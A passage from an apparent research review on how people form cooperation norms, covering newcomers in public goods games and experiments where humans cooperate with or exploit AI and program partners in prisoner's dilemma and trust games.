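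Dissenting newcomers contributed according to their own views in their first round, but from the second round on their contributions were closer to what the established members considered right. Punishment was probably one reason. Newcomers who gave 5 tokens or fewer received 1.58 punishment points on average, compared with 0.76 for established members who gave as little. Each point cost the recipient 3 tokens.

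Players' normative expectations changed much less. Right after the switch, their guesses about what the new group considered appropriate correlated strongly (0.72) with their guesses about the old group. This is reasonable, because they knew almost nothing about the new members. It suggests that their normative expectations were largely about students in general, or that they assumed others agreed with them.

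Otten and colleagues conclude that newcomers adapted to what the group did without adopting its view of what people ought to do. If so, empirical expectations adjust to a new group faster than normative ones. However, the researchers did not ask players to predict contributions, so newcomers may have given more only to avoid punishment.

Findings differ on whether newcomers follow the group more or less closely than established members do. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* reports that newcomers' contributions correlated less strongly with the group average than established members' did (0.13 compared with 0.21), although the correlation grew stronger the longer they stayed. In the Utrecht study, by contrast, newcomers followed their companions' contributions more closely than established members did. A review, *Social norm dynamics and cooperation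 in changing groups*, finds that newcomers generally cooperate less at first and then adjust, but that their norms and sense of belonging do not necessarily change as well.

### One program among three people

Replacing a human partner with a computer program is a more drastic change. Earlier researchers used computer partners to test whether players were confused, but researchers can also use them to test whether expectations depend on who the partner is.

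Mutzner and colleagues had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one program. They told some participants that the fourth member was a human and others that it was an AI. The program always gave all 100 tokens, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The researchers had predicted that people would contribute less when they thought the fourth member was an AI.

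Contributions under the two labels differed by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and a formal test showed that they were equivalent to within 5 tokens out of 100. This estimate compares players whose groups had contributed the same amounts in the previous round, so a small effect could have built up to slightly more than 5 tokens over the game.

Expectations were also similar under both labels. The median empirical expectation, 40.8 tokens, almost matched the median actual contribution of 41.0, while the median normative answer was 45.6. In the groups with a supposed AI, the normative answer was 4.3 tokens above actual contributions, compared with 4.8 in the other groups.

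But similar averages do not show that expectations *influenced* people in the same way, especially because players stated their expectations only after the game. The question about contributions also asked about other people in the group, and some players may have left the AI out of their answers.

The best evidence on influence is how players responded to the group's previous contributions. They gave more after the others had given more, and the estimated response was almost the same whether the group included a supposed human or a supposed AI. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the response with a supposed human could have been anywhere from zero to almost twice the response with a supposed AI.

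The design also made it hard for players to treat the program differently, because they saw only the group's total contribution, not who had given what. If the three people each gave 40 tokens, the total would be 220 when the program gave everything and 120 when it gave nothing. Yet players' average contributions differed by only a few tokens across the program's three strategies. Since players barely responded to what the program did, their lack of response to its label is not very surprising.

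Players grouped with an AI also still had two other humans in their group. Each token a player kept cost each of those two 0.375 tokens, whatever the fourth member was. Someone who felt no obligation to an AI could therefore have contributed just as much for the sake of the two humans.

### Expecting cooperation and defecting anyway

In a two-player game, the partner is easy to identify and no other human loses if the player defects. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had Americans play one-shot games with either a human or an AI. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games in Japan.

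One game was a prisoner's dilemma and the other was a trust game. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for herself and none for her partner.

| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: expected cooperation | 59% | 51% | 48% | 45% |
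| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Trust game, second player: expected cooperation | 79% | 83% | 82% | 70% |
| Trust game, second player: cooperated | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |

The trust game is the clearest test because the second player decides after learning that her partner has cooperated. Americans expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, but they were less than half as likely to return the AI's cooperation as a human's. Expecting the AI to cooperate, or even knowing that it had, was not enough to make most of them cooperate.

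In Japan, the difference between human and AI partners was smaller and not statistically significant. Japanese players who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had (2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6). As with the comparison of Spain and China, two national samples can differ in many ways besides culture, but the results show that exploiting a cooperative program is not universal.

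Bicchieri's theory offers one explanation for the American results. A player may expect the program to cooperate without believing that anyone thinks she ought to cooperate with it. She then has the empirical expectation but not the normative one. If she feels no obligation to cooperate, she can take advantage of the program's expected cooperation by defecting, which earns her 100 points instead of 70.

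Karpus and colleagues did not ask players what they thought others considered right, so this explanation remains untested. Players may also have cared less about the AI's earnings, or felt that a program could not be disappointed. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that players were considerably more generous and reciprocal towards a machine when they knew a human would receive its earnings. This fits both a concern for other people's money and a sense of obligation, since a human who receives the money may think that players ought to cooperate.

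Players may also care about what other people do when they face a program. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. Some played with humans and others with AI agents, and the main results come from those who were told which kind of partner they had. Agents that always cooperated received less cooperation than humans did. Agents designed to balance their own interests with the common interest sometimes broke their promises, but people cooperated with them about as much as with other humans.

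A reliably cooperative partner therefore did not get the most cooperation. Of the perceptions and beliefs that Wang and colleagues measured, the strongest predictor of a participant's cooperation was how much she thought *other participants*, who were not her partners, had cooperated in the same situation. She may have treated their behaviour as a guide to how people normally act towards such an agent. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the game, so participants may also have assumed that others had acted as they themselves had.

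### Repeated games with a program

*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared human and artificial partners in one-shot and finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the one-shot games, participants were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a human, unlike the Americans in the earlier study. In the repeated games, participants were less likely to cooperate with the agent. Those who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to defect if the partner was an artificial agent, even though the agent was acting on behalf of a human.

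These players may have felt no obligation to the agent, but self-interest could also explain their behavior. In a repeated game, they had more to gain by exploiting the agent if they thought a program was less likely to retaliate than a human. A prediction for a single round does not show whether they thought so.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied a program that did retaliate. Their 234 participants played seven indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against a chatbot based on the language model GPT-5.2. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the other player earned none.

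With these payoffs, a selfish player should cooperate if she thinks her partner is at least 27 per cent likely to use Grim rather than always defect. The chatbot began by cooperating in at least about nine in ten games and usually punished defection, so even a player with no sense of obligation would profit from cooperating with it.

Yet people who could not exchange messages with the chatbot cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. These players may have expected too little cooperation from the chatbot, or they may have expected it to cooperate but underestimated its response to defection.

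Talking to the chatbot made a large difference. Participants cooperated with it in 84 per cent of rounds if they could chat before each game, and in 85 per cent if they could chat before every round. People who chatted with a human before every round cooperated in 76 per cent. This gap of about 8 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The two groups also played in different laboratories, so the gap is only weak evidence that people prefer to cooperate with a chatbot. But there is no sign that people who could talk to their partner cooperated less with a chatbot than with a human.

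Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of participants cooperated unconditionally with the chatbot when they could chat before every round, compared with 15 per cent of those who chatted with a human. With a human partner, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move. These estimates are uncertain because an unconditional cooperator and a player who copies the partner's last move behave the same until someone defects, and only 16 per cent of rounds with the chatbot came after a defection in the same game.

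Chatting could have raised cooperation by changing players' expectations. The chatbot often said it would defect if the player did, which could give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. But players also made promises in the chat, and may have felt obliged to keep them even though their partner was a machine. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask players what they expected from their partner or what they thought they ought to do, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.
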